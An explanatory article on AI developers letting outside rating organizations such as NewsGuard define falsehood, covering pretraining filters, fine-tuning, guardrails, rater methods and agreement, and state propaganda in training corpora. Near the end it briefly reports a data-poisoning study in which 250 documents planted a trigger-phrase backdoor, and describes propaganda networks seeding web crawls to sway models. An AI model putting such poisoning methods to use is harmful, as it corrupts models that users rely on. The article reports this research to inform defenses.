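# Delegating the definition of falsehood to outside rating organizations in model training

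## What does it mean to let an outside organization define falsehood for a model?

A rating organization is a company or nonprofit, separate from the developer of an AI model, that judges how reliable news sources are or whether particular claims are true. Some publish source ratings, which give a whole website or publisher a score or a pass/fail verdict. Some keep false-claim lists, which record specific claims they have judged false. A single entry in either is a listing, and the rater's written explanation of why a listed claim is false is a debunk. AI developers can use listings to choose the text a model learns from, to train the model further, or to check its answers. A developer that does so lets the rating organization partly decide what the model will treat as false.

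The best-documented seller of such data is NewsGuard, a New York company that the journalist Steven Brill and the former Wall Street Journal publisher Gordon Crovitz founded in 2018. One of its listings concerns a story that the Pravda network, a set of more than 200 websites that spread pro-Kremlin propaganda, amplified in 2025. The story was that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had staged drone incidents at airports to increase demand for military spending. NewsGuard judged it false, and its analysts then asked leading chatbots whether it was true. Several said yes and cited Pravda articles, according to NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025).

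The analysts put the same question to a commercial language model that they had equipped with NewsGuard's two datasets. The source ratings excluded Pravda sites from the pages the model could draw on. When a question or draft answer matched an entry in the false-claim list, the software gave the model that entry and its debunk. This time the model answered that the story was false.

NewsGuard was both the rater and the developer here, and it was testing its own product. An AI company could use the same method. Brill explained that the system replaced the false articles with the debunk: "That's the only data that our machine had." The model repeated this one account of drones at German airports, which was correct, without checking it independently.

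### Where a listing can enter

The Merz test worked entirely at the moment of answering. A developer can bring in the same listing much earlier.

Models first learn from large collections of text, much of it from the web. A pretraining filter is a rule that removes documents before that training starts, and a developer could use one to drop every site below a certain source rating. This would remove the Pravda articles about Merz, along with everything else on those sites. The model would then encounter the story less often, but it would not learn from the filter that the story is false.

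Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The developer would use the listing to write questions about Merz and the drones in many wordings, each with an answer based on the debunk. After fine-tuning, the verdict stays in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, until someone trains the model again.

Developers also train models using scores from a reward model, which learns to predict the grades people give sample answers. If the graders consult a list of false claims and mark down every answer that affirms the Merz story, the listing influences the main model through the grades and then the reward model, which makes it hard to trace a particular answer back to the listing.

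A chatbot with web access usually searches first and writes its answer from the pages it finds. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or grounding. Source ratings can determine which pages rank high and which the chatbot never receives.

Finally, a runtime guardrail is a check that runs while the model answers, without changing its weights. It can compare the question or the draft answer with the false-claim list, then add the debunking, block the answer or send the user elsewhere. If NewsGuard withdrew the Merz listing, a guardrail connected to the live list would stop enforcing it the same day, while a fine-tuned model would keep giving the old verdict.

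The choice of dataset matters as much as the stage, because a source rating contains no verdict on any particular claim. A model trained only on source ratings may discount a true report from a low-rated site and accept a false one from a high-rated site. *Safeguarding Generative AI Models from Spreading Misinformation with Transparently Sourced Data* (McCoole and Kane, 2023), a pitch to developers on NewsGuard's behalf, proposed that they fine-tune models on the source ratings, so that the models treat trustworthy and untrustworthy sites differently, and reserve the false-claim list for checking outputs.

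### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

A developer who imports a rating organization's listing is trying to make the model truthful, meaning that it says what is true. Truthfulness differs from honesty, which means saying what one believes, with the confidence one has. A well-informed honest speaker will also be truthful, but an honest speaker who is mistaken can say something false, and a dishonest speaker can say something true without believing it.

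A model could easily learn about the drone incidents mainly from Pravda articles, since Brill put the network's output at about 18,000 articles for each false claim. If a user asked about Merz, the model might say there is a 70% chance that the chancellor staged the incidents. This answer would be wrong but honest, because 70% is the estimate the model's training left it with.

Suppose developers then fine-tune that model on the debunk until it answers "No, that claim is false" to any question resembling the training questions, and nothing else in it changes. When a user asks for a forecast of German defense policy, it still reasons as though the government had faked the drones. Its answer about Merz is now true, but the model is repeating a label it does not believe. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the full sense, but "believe" here requires only an estimate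 that shows up across many tasks and wordings and that a single trained answer can contradict.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Formally, P(claim is true | stated confidence = p) = p for every value of p the model uses. A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated. Of 100 claims that a calibrated model makes with 70% confidence, about 30 are false, and the Merz story may be one of them.

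Lists of false claims make it harder to calibrate a model, because a verdict of "false" comes without a probability. Suppose a rating organization is wrong about 3 listings in 100. A model that repeats every verdict with 100% confidence would be right only 97% of the time. The developer could train it to express 97% confidence instead, but would first have to know the organization's error rate.

When NewsGuard rates sources, it counts a claim as false only where clear evidence contradicts it. Matt Skibinski, its chief operating officer, explained this rule in an exchange that appears in the Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*. He conceded that a Chinese state outlet may therefore publish falsehoods that nobody can prove false, but defended the rule as far better than guessing, which is probably right for a rating organization. But if a model took its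 definition of falsehood from such verdicts, "false" would mean "contradicted by evidence that the rater could get", and a claim's absence from the rater's list of false claims would be very weak evidence that it was true.

### Who is known to use the data

There is little public evidence that any AI developer has trained a model on outside ratings, but there is better evidence that Microsoft used them in its search engine and, through search, in its chatbot.

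NewsGuard has advertised "NewsGuard for AI" for model training since launching it on February 15, 2023, under the tagline "Training Machines with Trust Data". NewsGuard (2023) described its false-claim list as machine-readable training text and recommended the data for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labeled. A NewsGuard sales page, *Detox Your AI*, offers ratings of 35,000 sources for "model training and RAG processes".

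Microsoft was already a NewsGuard customer, under a new three-year licensing agreement announced in June 2021 (NewsGuard, 2021). In February 2023, Crovitz tried the query "NATO soldiers fighting in Ukraine" in Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot later renamed Copilot. The chatbot replied that the question was disputed, that NewsGuard rated the BBC, which had reported no NATO troops in the country, as trustworthy, and that the opposing view came from unreliable sources. Microsoft explained in Semafor's *Can journalists teach AI to tell the truth?* (2023) that NewsGuard's data was one "important signal" in Bing search and that Bing Chat inherited it "as part of the grounding technique". Grounding of this kind uses retrieval and does not change the model's weights.

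NewsGuard's leaders spoke more loosely. In a NewsGuard (2023) statement that July, Brill said Microsoft "has shown with Bing Chat that this training works". Yet NewsGuard's executives had told Semafor that Microsoft had not explained exactly how it used their data, so Brill's use of the word "training" is weak evidence that Bing Chat was trained on it. NewsGuard's other accounts are compatible with retrieval alone. In *How Microsoft Uses NewsGuard to Support its Trusted, Transparent Technology*, McCoole (2023) wrote that Bing Chat "can access" the ratings and the false-claim list. NewsGuard's *Microsoft’s Copilot* (2024), a case study for prospective customers, likewise presents the ratings and debunks as material that Copilot can reference in its output.

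That arrangement seems to be over. According to The Daily Wire's *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard*, a Microsoft spokesman said in late 2025 that the company "did not renew" its contract with NewsGuard. The Daily Wire is a conservative outlet that NewsGuard rates as unreliable, and it doesn't quote the spokesman on when the contract ended.

Microsoft still uses outside judgments but identifies the partners that supply them only by type. In its March 2026 report under the European Union's code of conduct on disinformation, Microsoft (2026) wrote that fact-checkers, news publishers and research organizations give it fact checks, trustworthiness indicators and early warnings of false narratives. It said such indicators help set a website's authority score in Bing, and that the same ranking applies to Bing's generative AI features. Microsoft (2025) had earlier described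 a runtime guardrail in Copilot Search. When Copilot Search flags a question or a draft answer as likely to mislead, it can withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. Microsoft did not connect those flags to any particular outside list.

The most direct statements about training came in June 2026, when Anthropic and Microsoft told the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, that they do not use NewsGuard data to train their models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not respond. NewsGuard does not disclose its clients, but Skibinski wrote to the site that "AI companies do not license our data about domestic news sites." Skibinski said AI companies had used only FAILSafe, a subset of the data on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. NewsGuard launched FAILSafe in March 2025 as a feed of false narratives and a database of the websites and accounts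 behind them, for use in retrieval and guardrails (NewsGuard, 2025). The announcement mentioned "our AI clients" but did not name any.

These answers deserve some weight because the article was an attack on NewsGuard's influence on AI, and an admission of training would have strengthened it. But the answers are narrow, since a company that does not train on NewsGuard's data may still use it for retrieval or guardrails, or may train on another rater's data. Skibinski's account, taken literally, also does not fit NewsGuard's own history, because FAILSafe did not exist in early 2023, when Bing Chat was citing NewsGuard's rating of the BBC. Perhaps Skibinski was thinking of Microsoft as a search customer.

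Later statements from developers add little. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) includes several developers' responses to a test NPR ran with NewsGuard. OpenAI pointed to its published rules for model behavior, which call for evidence from "reliable sources". Anthropic said it designs Claude to give accurate and balanced information. Meta came closest to describing a pretraining filter when it said its protections begin with "filtering the data the model learns from", but it gave no criterion for the filtering. None of the developers named a rating organization in the quoted responses.

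NewsGuard's leaders complain about the lack of uptake. When the company launched its own chatbot in 2026, Crovitz told CNN's Stelter, in *This chatbot wants to solve AI’s news problem*, that the leading models "have not taken steps to disinfect themselves". That chatbot is the fullest public case of delegation. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in September, in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*, that it answers only from the roughly 12,000 sources that meet NewsGuard's standard, out of more than 36,000 evaluated, and also uses the company's database of debunked claims. Here too, the ratings affect what the chatbot retrieves, and Brill told Stelter that NewsGuard does not train on publishers' content.

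Few fact-checking organizations have formal agreements with AI companies. Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers a survey of 141 organizations in 71 countries, of which 2.9%, or about four, had such an agreement in 2025, down from 5% the year before. But 62.8% did not block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so many fact checks probably reach training collections as ordinary text. According to research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, which NPR described, fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve a model's answers about false narratives. Training on these articles is still not delegation, because the developer gives the fact-checkers' verdicts no special authority over the other pages in the collection.

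### Why a developer might delegate

Cost is the most obvious reason to use an outside organization's ratings. According to Semafor, NewsGuard employed about 45 journalists in early 2023 to rate 30,000 news sources. A developer that wanted the same coverage would have to hire its own staff or buy a license. A license also gives the developer access to NewsGuard's expertise. At the launch, NewsGuard advertised that it had analysts who specialize in Russian and Chinese disinformation, election claims and health hoaxes.

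A model's training data ends at some date, but false stories about the news keep appearing after it. In March 2025, NewsGuard was adding an average of three state-sponsored narratives a week to a database of more than 500. Retrieval and guardrails can use these updates immediately, but a pretraining filter can apply them only when the next model is trained.

A developer that turns down outside raters still depends on somebody's judgment. An OpenAI safety engineer, speaking anonymously to Semafor, said that graders for the company's earlier models scored answers on how convincing and accurate they sounded. A grader who did not know the subject could reward a wrong answer. NewsGuard uses this weakness to market its ratings. *How AI Companies Can Use NewsGuard Trust Data* (McCoole, 2023) contrasts the company's published criteria with crowdsourced opinion and with "outsourced labor applying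 secret criteria". The OpenAI engineer saw the manual ratings as a useful step toward AI systems that would judge reliability better than any manual process.

The last reason is distance from political judgments. A developer that licenses a list can point to another organization's criteria when someone objects to an answer. Facebook considered NewsGuard's ratings but never bought them, in part because it was wary of becoming the "arbiter of truth", so it evidently did not think a license would keep it out of political disputes. Microsoft was challenged over its choice of rater, even though the judgments were NewsGuard's. In December 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wrote to ask Microsoft why it was promoting and funding NewsGuard's media-literacy program, alleging that NewsGuard was ideologically biased.

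## How are source ratings and lists of false claims made?

Microsoft's choice of rater mattered because rating organizations do not all judge the same things or require the same evidence. NewsGuard's published procedures for its false-claim list and source ratings show that a single listing involves many decisions.

### NewsGuard's false-claim list

NewsGuard calls the entries in its list of false claims "False Claim Fingerprints". According to its *False Claim Fingerprints Process*, the work begins with monitoring, and analysts find suspicious stories while rating the news sources that account for 95% of online engagement. They also use AI tools to watch known publishers of false claims, and analysts who know the relevant languages follow Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. The team that covers Russian influence campaigns routinely reviews more than 380 sources. NewsGuard sets up rapid-response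 teams for elections and wars.

A potentially false story gets the tag "Claim Under Review" while analysts investigate whether it is true. They look at primary documents and public data, consult experts, and draw on outlets that NewsGuard itself has rated credible. The story goes on the list only if the evidence shows it is "clearly false". The analyst then writes the debunk, which describes the claim, how it emerged, where it spread and the evidence against it. Several layers of editors and NewsGuard's co-CEOs review the text.

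The data entry comes last and is the part that software uses. It contains web addresses and text snippets from examples of the claim, along with related search terms and hashtags. Analysts also record where and when the claim started, where it has spread and how much harm it could do, and they add new variants as they find them. A guardrail like the one in the Merz test needs these examples because users' questions rarely match the listing's wording.

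On its sales page *False Claim Fingerprints*, NewsGuard advertises more than 42,000 recorded instances of false claims and says that 73% of the time it flags high-risk claims before any public reporting or fact check. That speed is useful to a developer, but it means there is often no second verdict to compare with NewsGuard's at first.

The false-claim list and the source ratings depend on each other. Well-rated outlets supply evidence against claims. When an unrated site repeats a listed claim, NewsGuard's software alerts analysts so that they can consider rating the site. If NewsGuard wrongly trusted an outlet, the mistake could spread to the false-claim list and from there to the ratings of other sites, so a developer that buys both datasets does not get two independent checks.

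### NewsGuard's source scores

NewsGuard scores a source from 0 to 100 by adding up points for nine pass-fail criteria. Under the April 2026 version of its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, a site earns the most points, 22, for not publishing false or egregiously misleading content "at a significant level". It earns 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, 12.5 each for correcting errors and for separating news from opinion, and 10 for avoiding deceptive headlines. The other 25 points are for transparency: 7.5 each for disclosing ownership and for labeling advertising, and 5 each for naming the people in charge and for naming authors.

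NewsGuard considers content egregiously misleading if it would give an average reader a significantly distorted view of the facts, for example by leaving out all of the overwhelming evidence against a claim. An analyst assesses a site, drafts a report called a Nutrition Label, and asks the publisher for comment if the site seems likely to fail a criterion. At least one senior editor and the co-CEOs review every label. NewsGuard calls sites that score below 60 "unreliable".

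This scoring can produce odd results. A site that failed only the 22-point criterion would score 78, which NewsGuard calls "Generally Credible". NewsGuard lists that failure among the reasons to fail the 18-point criterion as well, but a site that failed both would still score 60 and avoid the "unreliable" label, unless it also lost points for not correcting its errors. An anonymous partisan blog that never publishes a falsehood could score 57.5 and count as unreliable if it failed on corrections (NewsGuard looks for at least one a year), on separating news from opinion, and on disclosing its owner, editor and authors. NewsGuard concedes that pass-fail scoring can be imprecise, but considers partial points unworkable when people have to rate thousands of sites.

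A source score measures journalistic practice, of which accuracy is one part. Microsoft, which includes the ratings in its classroom search tool, reminds teachers who use them that the ratings apply to whole sites, not to individual articles.

### Other rating organizations

Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website, had reviewed 10,808 sources by July 2026, according to its *About This Data*. Ad Fontes Media, an American company, rates individual articles and shows, then combines the results. The company's *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021) describes its scale. The Global Disinformation Index, a British nonprofit, rates news sites for advertisers by the risk that they carry disinformation. Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of "perennial sources", meaning sources whose reliability they have repeatedly debated.

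Fact-checkers judge individual claims rather than whole sources. Many belong to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit, launched in 2015. Its code requires members to hold every claim to the same standard, avoid concentrating on one political side, and disclose their sources and methods. Applicants choose much of the evidence that supports their applications. For example, IFCN's *The Washington Post Fact Checker* (2017), an application file, includes a request for links to ten fact checks that best represent the applicant's work.

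| Rating organization | What it judges | Scale | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard (source ratings) | Whole site | 0 to 100 | Nine pass-fail criteria |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | Whole source | 0 (best) to 10 (worst) for factual reporting | Failed fact checks 40%, sourcing 25%, transparency 25%, one-sidedness 10% |
| Ad Fontes Media | Articles and shows, combined into a source score | 0 to 64 | At least three analysts per article, from the left, right and center |
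| Global Disinformation Index | Whole site | Risk levels from minimum to maximum | Sample articles, ownership and editorial policies |
| IFCN fact-checkers | One claim | Varies; some use no scale | Published evidence and sources |
| Wikipedia editors | Whole source, sometimes by topic | Labels such as "generally reliable" and "deprecated" | Consensus in past discussions |

These organizations also use one another's work. Under Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, reviewers read at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories, but the largest part of the factual score depends on how many uncorrected failures the source has in outside fact checks over five years. Cases of misinformation that the reviewers document themselves are added to that count. Because the score uses a count and not a rate, a large outlet that fact-checkers watch closely has more chances to fail than a small one they ignore.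 The weighting also limits how much failed fact checks can lower the overall score. A source with ten failed fact checks and perfect marks for everything else would score 4.0, or "Mostly Factual".

### Choosing the claim, wording it and reducing the verdict

Fact-checkers have to choose a claim before they can judge it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, makes software that processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. Full Fact defines a claim as "the checkable part of any sentence", and uses a language model to discard predictions and other claims that fact-checkers can't verify. That leaves tens of thousands of sentences, and people choose among those. PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, chooses statements by asking whether they are significant, sound wrong and are likely to spread.

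Fact-checkers with different priorities produce very different collections. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) examined over 22,000 fact checks and found that 28.65% of those from Snopes had verdicts of true or mostly true, against 10.95% of those from PolitiFact. The gap exists because Snopes puts more effort into confirming true claims, not because the public figures and rumors it covers are more truthful.

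The wording of a claim can also change the verdict. Snopes checked the claim that members of Congress had voted in 2022 to award themselves a 21% pay raise, and rated it false. PolitiFact checked a shorter version, that members "gave themselves a 21% pay raise", and rated it mostly false. Both found that salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact gave the claim some credit because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.

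Many statements also contain several claims. *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (Nieminen and Sankari, 2021) examined a random sample of 858 PolitiFact fact checks and found that a third gave one rating to a statement with more than one claim. If a politician calls an opponent an ex-convict and an immigrant, and only one of these is true, "half true" describes neither claim. NewsGuard's Merz listing also combines two claims, an act (staging the drone incidents) and a motive (increasing demand for military spending). One verdict is enough for this listing because if nobody staged the incidents, there was no motive for staging them. If the act were real and only the motive were in dispute, the two claims would need separate verdicts.

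A developer who wants yes/no training labels has to decide how to label claims rated "half true". That choice can change how often fact-checkers appear to disagree, as it did in an early draft of a study by Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Lim compared ratings from PolitiFact with those from the Washington Post's Fact Checker, which gives misleading claims one to four "Pinocchios". The draft counted "Half True" and "Two Pinocchios" as true, and "Mostly False" and "Three Pinocchios" as false, so 14 of 70 statements received "two completely opposite ratings". But when Poynter (2017) checked the original five-point scales, it found no statement that one fact-checker had put at the top and the other at the bottom. Most of the variation was in the middle, where the draft's cutoff had turned neighboring grades into opposites.

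Source scores raise the same problem. NewsGuard used to show a green mark for scores of 60 and above and a red one for lower scores. It then switched to displaying the full score, as its *Note to Users* explains. Researchers still use the 60-point cutoff. For example, *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* classified every site below 60 as unreliable, so a site with 59 points got the same label as one with none.

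### Claims that nobody can refute

Under its written criteria, NewsGuard counts a claim as false only when the evidence against it is so clear that a reasonable person taking care with the facts would be unlikely to make it. As Skibinski conceded, a state outlet can therefore escape penalty for falsehoods that nobody can disprove, and this can be a large advantage.

Suppose a state news agency publishes 20 false claims in every 100, but its government seals hospital records and keeps foreign reporters out, so outsiders can refute only one of the 20. A newspaper in a country with open courts and public records publishes 4 false claims in every 100, and outsiders can refute three of them. So three times as many false claims count against the newspaper, even though it publishes a fifth as many.

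NewsGuard partly compensates for this. It says that "in some cases" a government-owned outlet will fail the 22-point criterion for uncritically repeating its owner's false claims, even if it quotes and attributes them accurately. Analysts still need evidence that the claims are false. They have more freedom under the 18-point criterion, which a site can fail for publishing poorly sourced information that is hard to verify.

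Repression can also lower the scores of independent outlets. NewsGuard deducts 5 points from a site that withholds its journalists' names to protect them, and acknowledges that this is a weakness of its system.

### How often raters agree

Raters of whole sites agree fairly well on which sites are better. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings: those of NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes; trust scores that eight professional fact-checkers had given to 60 sites; and two compilations of existing lists. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

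The six sets were not fully independent. One of them, the Iffy index, is a compilation of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated as having low credibility. Lin and colleagues also treated every site missing from that index as reliable, so one site that the fact-checkers had given the lowest possible score got the highest possible score in this set. This crude coding probably explains some of the weaker correlations. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, another combined rating, takes a similar shortcut by giving the maximum score to all 892 web domains it took from a world ranking of universities.

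Raters can also rank sites similarly and still disagree about which ones fail, which matters more than the correlation to a developer that filters by cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.60 on a common scale from 0 to 1, Lin and colleagues found that 80% of the sites rated by the fact-checkers would fail, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes. Much of that gap comes from the choice of sites, since 40 of the 60 that the fact-checkers rated were hyperpartisan or fake-news sites. But raters also differed in strictness. NewsGuard gave the Chicago Tribune 0.92, while the fact-checkers gave it 0.58.

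The main difficulty in comparing fact-checkers' verdicts on individual claims is finding claims that two of them have checked. The published version of *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) found that only about one statement in ten had been checked by both PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Of the 77 statements they shared, 49 had the same rating and 22 had a similar one. The two agreed well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often on statements in the range of "half true" or "mostly false".

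Lee and colleagues had a larger sample. They used text-matching software to pair claims that Snopes and PolitiFact had both checked between 2016 and 2022, and found 749 matches, of which 521 (69.6%) had identical ratings. Then they read the other 228 by hand:

- In 98 cases the rating systems differed. Snopes has labels such as "Miscaptioned" that PolitiFact lacks.
- In 59 cases the fact-checkers had focused on different aspects of the claim, as with the congressional pay raise.
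- In 57 cases the software had paired claims that were similar but not the same.
- In 13 cases Snopes had found a claim unproven and PolitiFact had debunked it. Snopes did this with a rumor that the rapper DMX took a COVID-19 vaccine shortly before a heart attack, which PolitiFact rated false three days later.

That left one real conflict, which is good evidence that the two organizations rarely contradict each other. But a developer who merged their databases would get the raw labels, which disagree in 30% of the matched pairs. Combining "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false" raises agreement only to 74.2%.

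*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in statements that Donald Trump made as president. Of 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, 22.6% did not appear in the Washington Post's database of more than 30,000 false and misleading claims. When both had rated a statement, they almost always agreed that it was false or misleading, but the severity of their ratings correlated at only 0.45. The study's design favored this agreement, because the Post's database contained only claims it had faulted. A statement that the Post had checked and found true would have been missing from the database, as would one it had never checked.

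High overall agreement can hide disagreement about the claims people argue over. In this invented example, two raters judge the same 100 claims:

| Type of claim | Number | Same verdict | Different verdicts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut | 85 | 85 | 0 | 100% |
| Contested | 15 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa to correct for chance agreement. It is κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each call 80 of 100 claims false, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so agreeing on 90% gives a kappa of about 0.69. Lim's draft reported a kappa of 0.52 for PolitiFact and the Post, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017). Kappa is still an average over all the claims, so it doesn't show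 which claims the raters disagree on.

A developer that only wants to stop a model from repeating crude hoaxes could use either rater, because the 85 clear-cut claims matter most for that purpose. If the developer wants to use the list to settle political arguments, the choice of rater would change the verdict on 10 of the 15 contested claims.

### Does agreement show that the verdicts are right?

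Some critics think fact-checkers attempt something impossible. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers give one rating to statements containing several facts, and judge predictions before anyone can know the outcome. They argued that both habits come from a naive assumption that political facts need no interpretation. A fact-checker who assumes this will mistake a real disagreement about the facts for a lie. Competent economists can disagree, for instance, about whether a tax cut created jobs, because the answer depends on what would have happened without it.

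Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the two had overgeneralized from anecdotes, some of them from organizations that did not check facts regularly. Amazeen also presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent, and argued that fact-checking is worthwhile as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception. The verdicts were consistent partly because Amazeen's research on political advertisements coded every degree of inaccuracy the same way. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain the agreement as easily as shared access to the truth.

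Nieminen and Sankari tested some of the original complaints on their PolitiFact sample. Besides the statements with several claims, they found that 11% of the fact checks rated something uncheckable, such as a prediction or a vague claim. But none of the fact checks accused a speaker of lying, which counts against the idea that fact-checkers are too quick to see lies. The complaints about method hold for a substantial minority of PolitiFact's work. They apply less to NewsGuard's list, which is supposed to contain only clearly false claims.

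Uscinski's point about shared bias is harder to answer, because comparing fact-checkers with one another can't rule it out. For a more independent check, Markowitz and colleagues investigated ten of Trump's statements themselves, without consulting published fact checks. All four researchers reached the same verdict on eight, and on the other two a single researcher thought the evidence too ambiguous to call the statement false. This supports the fact-checkers, but ten statements are very few, and four academics may share the fact-checkers' politics. A better test would use claims that were uncertain when fact-checkers judged them and that later evidence resolved.

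## What happens when a source list decides which text a model is trained on?

A developer who uses source ratings to filter pretraining data applies them to whole websites. The data usually comes from a crawl, a bulk download of web pages. Common Crawl, the public archive behind many training sets, publishes a crawl of roughly 2 billion items every month and stores each item with its web address. The filter looks up the address's domain, the part that names the site, in the list of ratings. It drops the item if the rating is too low, regardless of the item's text, and the model trains on the rest.

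A milder version keeps the site but trains the model on fewer of its pages. With a weight of 0.4, training would include about 4,000 of a site's 10,000 articles. If 3% of the site's articles are false, about 3% of the sampled ones will be too, because the articles are sampled without regard to content.

The developer also has to decide what to do with unrated sites, which are nearly all sites. Even NewsGuard's list covers only a tiny fraction of the millions of domains in a crawl. The developer can drop only low-rated sites, which keeps every unrated one, including a propaganda site that opened last week, or keep only well-rated sites, which excludes most of the web. Google researchers built a corpus of the second kind for a different purpose, to compare training on news with training on general web text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*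 (2019) compared C4, their cleaned-up version of Common Crawl, with a variant that kept only pages from a list of news domains.

### What one listing removes

Suppose a site has 10,000 articles in the crawl and 3% of them are false. Dropping the site removes 300 false articles and 9,700 that are not false. The loss matters little if other outlets covered the same events, and more if the site was the only one reporting on its town. The decision is much easier for a site that publishes hardly anything except propaganda.

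If unlisted sites had copied each of the 300 false articles five times, the crawl would have held 1,800 copies of the false stories, and 1,500 would remain after filtering. The filter would have cut the model's exposure to them by only a sixth.

Developers usually remove duplicates as well as filtering by source, and the order of the two steps can determine whether a story first published on a listed site stays in the training data. If they filter first, deduplication will keep one of the copies from an unlisted site. If they deduplicate first and happen to keep the original, the filter will remove the story.

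The cutoff adds errors of its own, because a site can fail NewsGuard's criterion on false content and still score well above 60.

### Blocklists in open corpora

The blocklists that developers have documented mostly target pornography. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes the Falcon models' training corpus and a list of about 4.6 million addresses banned from it. About 98% of them are adult sites, and most of the others are phishing or malware sites. The developers blocked categories likely to contain adult or malicious content, spam or unstructured text.

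OSCAR 22.01, a multilingual corpus, filters adult content with the help of UT1, a blocklist that schools use to control internet access. UT1's adult section has about 3.7 million entries, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). UT1 also has a "fakenews" category, according to a list published by OpenWrt, a router software project. OSCAR's developers mention using UT1 only for adult content.

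C4's best-known filter checked words instead of web addresses. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) explains that the filter removed every document containing any entry from a public list of "bad words". FineWeb, a newer corpus of more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), also uses simple rules to reduce toxicity, according to *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). Those rules evidently let state propaganda through, since FineWeb and its multilingual sister corpus contain millions of articles from state-controlled outlets.

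RefinedWeb's developers tested their imported list on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million (0.73%). Fewer than 100 of the listed domains were mistakes, among them pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms, but they had so many pages that they made up a significant part of what the list removed. The developers took these domains off the list. A reliability list could fail in the same way, because one wrong verdict on a large publisher can remove more text than thousands of correct verdicts on small ones.

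Developers of closed models disclose much less. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found a blocklist of web addresses only in Falcon's. It found no mention of any filter for harmful content for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Some of these developers may well filter by source without reporting it.

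### Propaganda in the training data

The argument for filtering is that training data already contains propaganda, which is hard to remove from a model after training. A developer can block a chatbot from retrieving a bad site, but a trained model has no separate record of what it learned from that site.

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) thinks the Pravda network is almost certainly meant to shape the answers of language models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) reports that the Common Crawl archive held 37 articles from the network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 English-language ones a year later. The network's English site publishes a sitemap, a directory of its pages that makes them easy for crawlers to collect.

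Forty thousand pages are a tiny part of the archive, and developers do not train on everything in it. DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from them. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the chat training that hides memorized text, but the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles were published.

DFRLab tested older propaganda by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether it could supply the rest. The model continued a January 2023 article about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine, from the Russian state outlet RT, almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model could not reproduce anything from a website in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Either Meta's own filters had removed the site, or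 the model was trained on it without memorizing any article.

Chance also affects which text a model is trained on. Common Crawl's software does not run JavaScript, so it saved only empty pages from several websites in Glassbridge, a pro-China network. Press releases on Glassbridge sites do load without JavaScript, and the model reproduced one nearly verbatim.

DFRLab also cites a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing a model's account of a war is probably much harder, because many other documents in the training set contradict the false version.

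*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies in Nature, gives better evidence that propaganda changes models' answers. The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long stretches of wording from about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%.

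Researchers could not inspect the training data of commercial models, so they gave the models the first ten words of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

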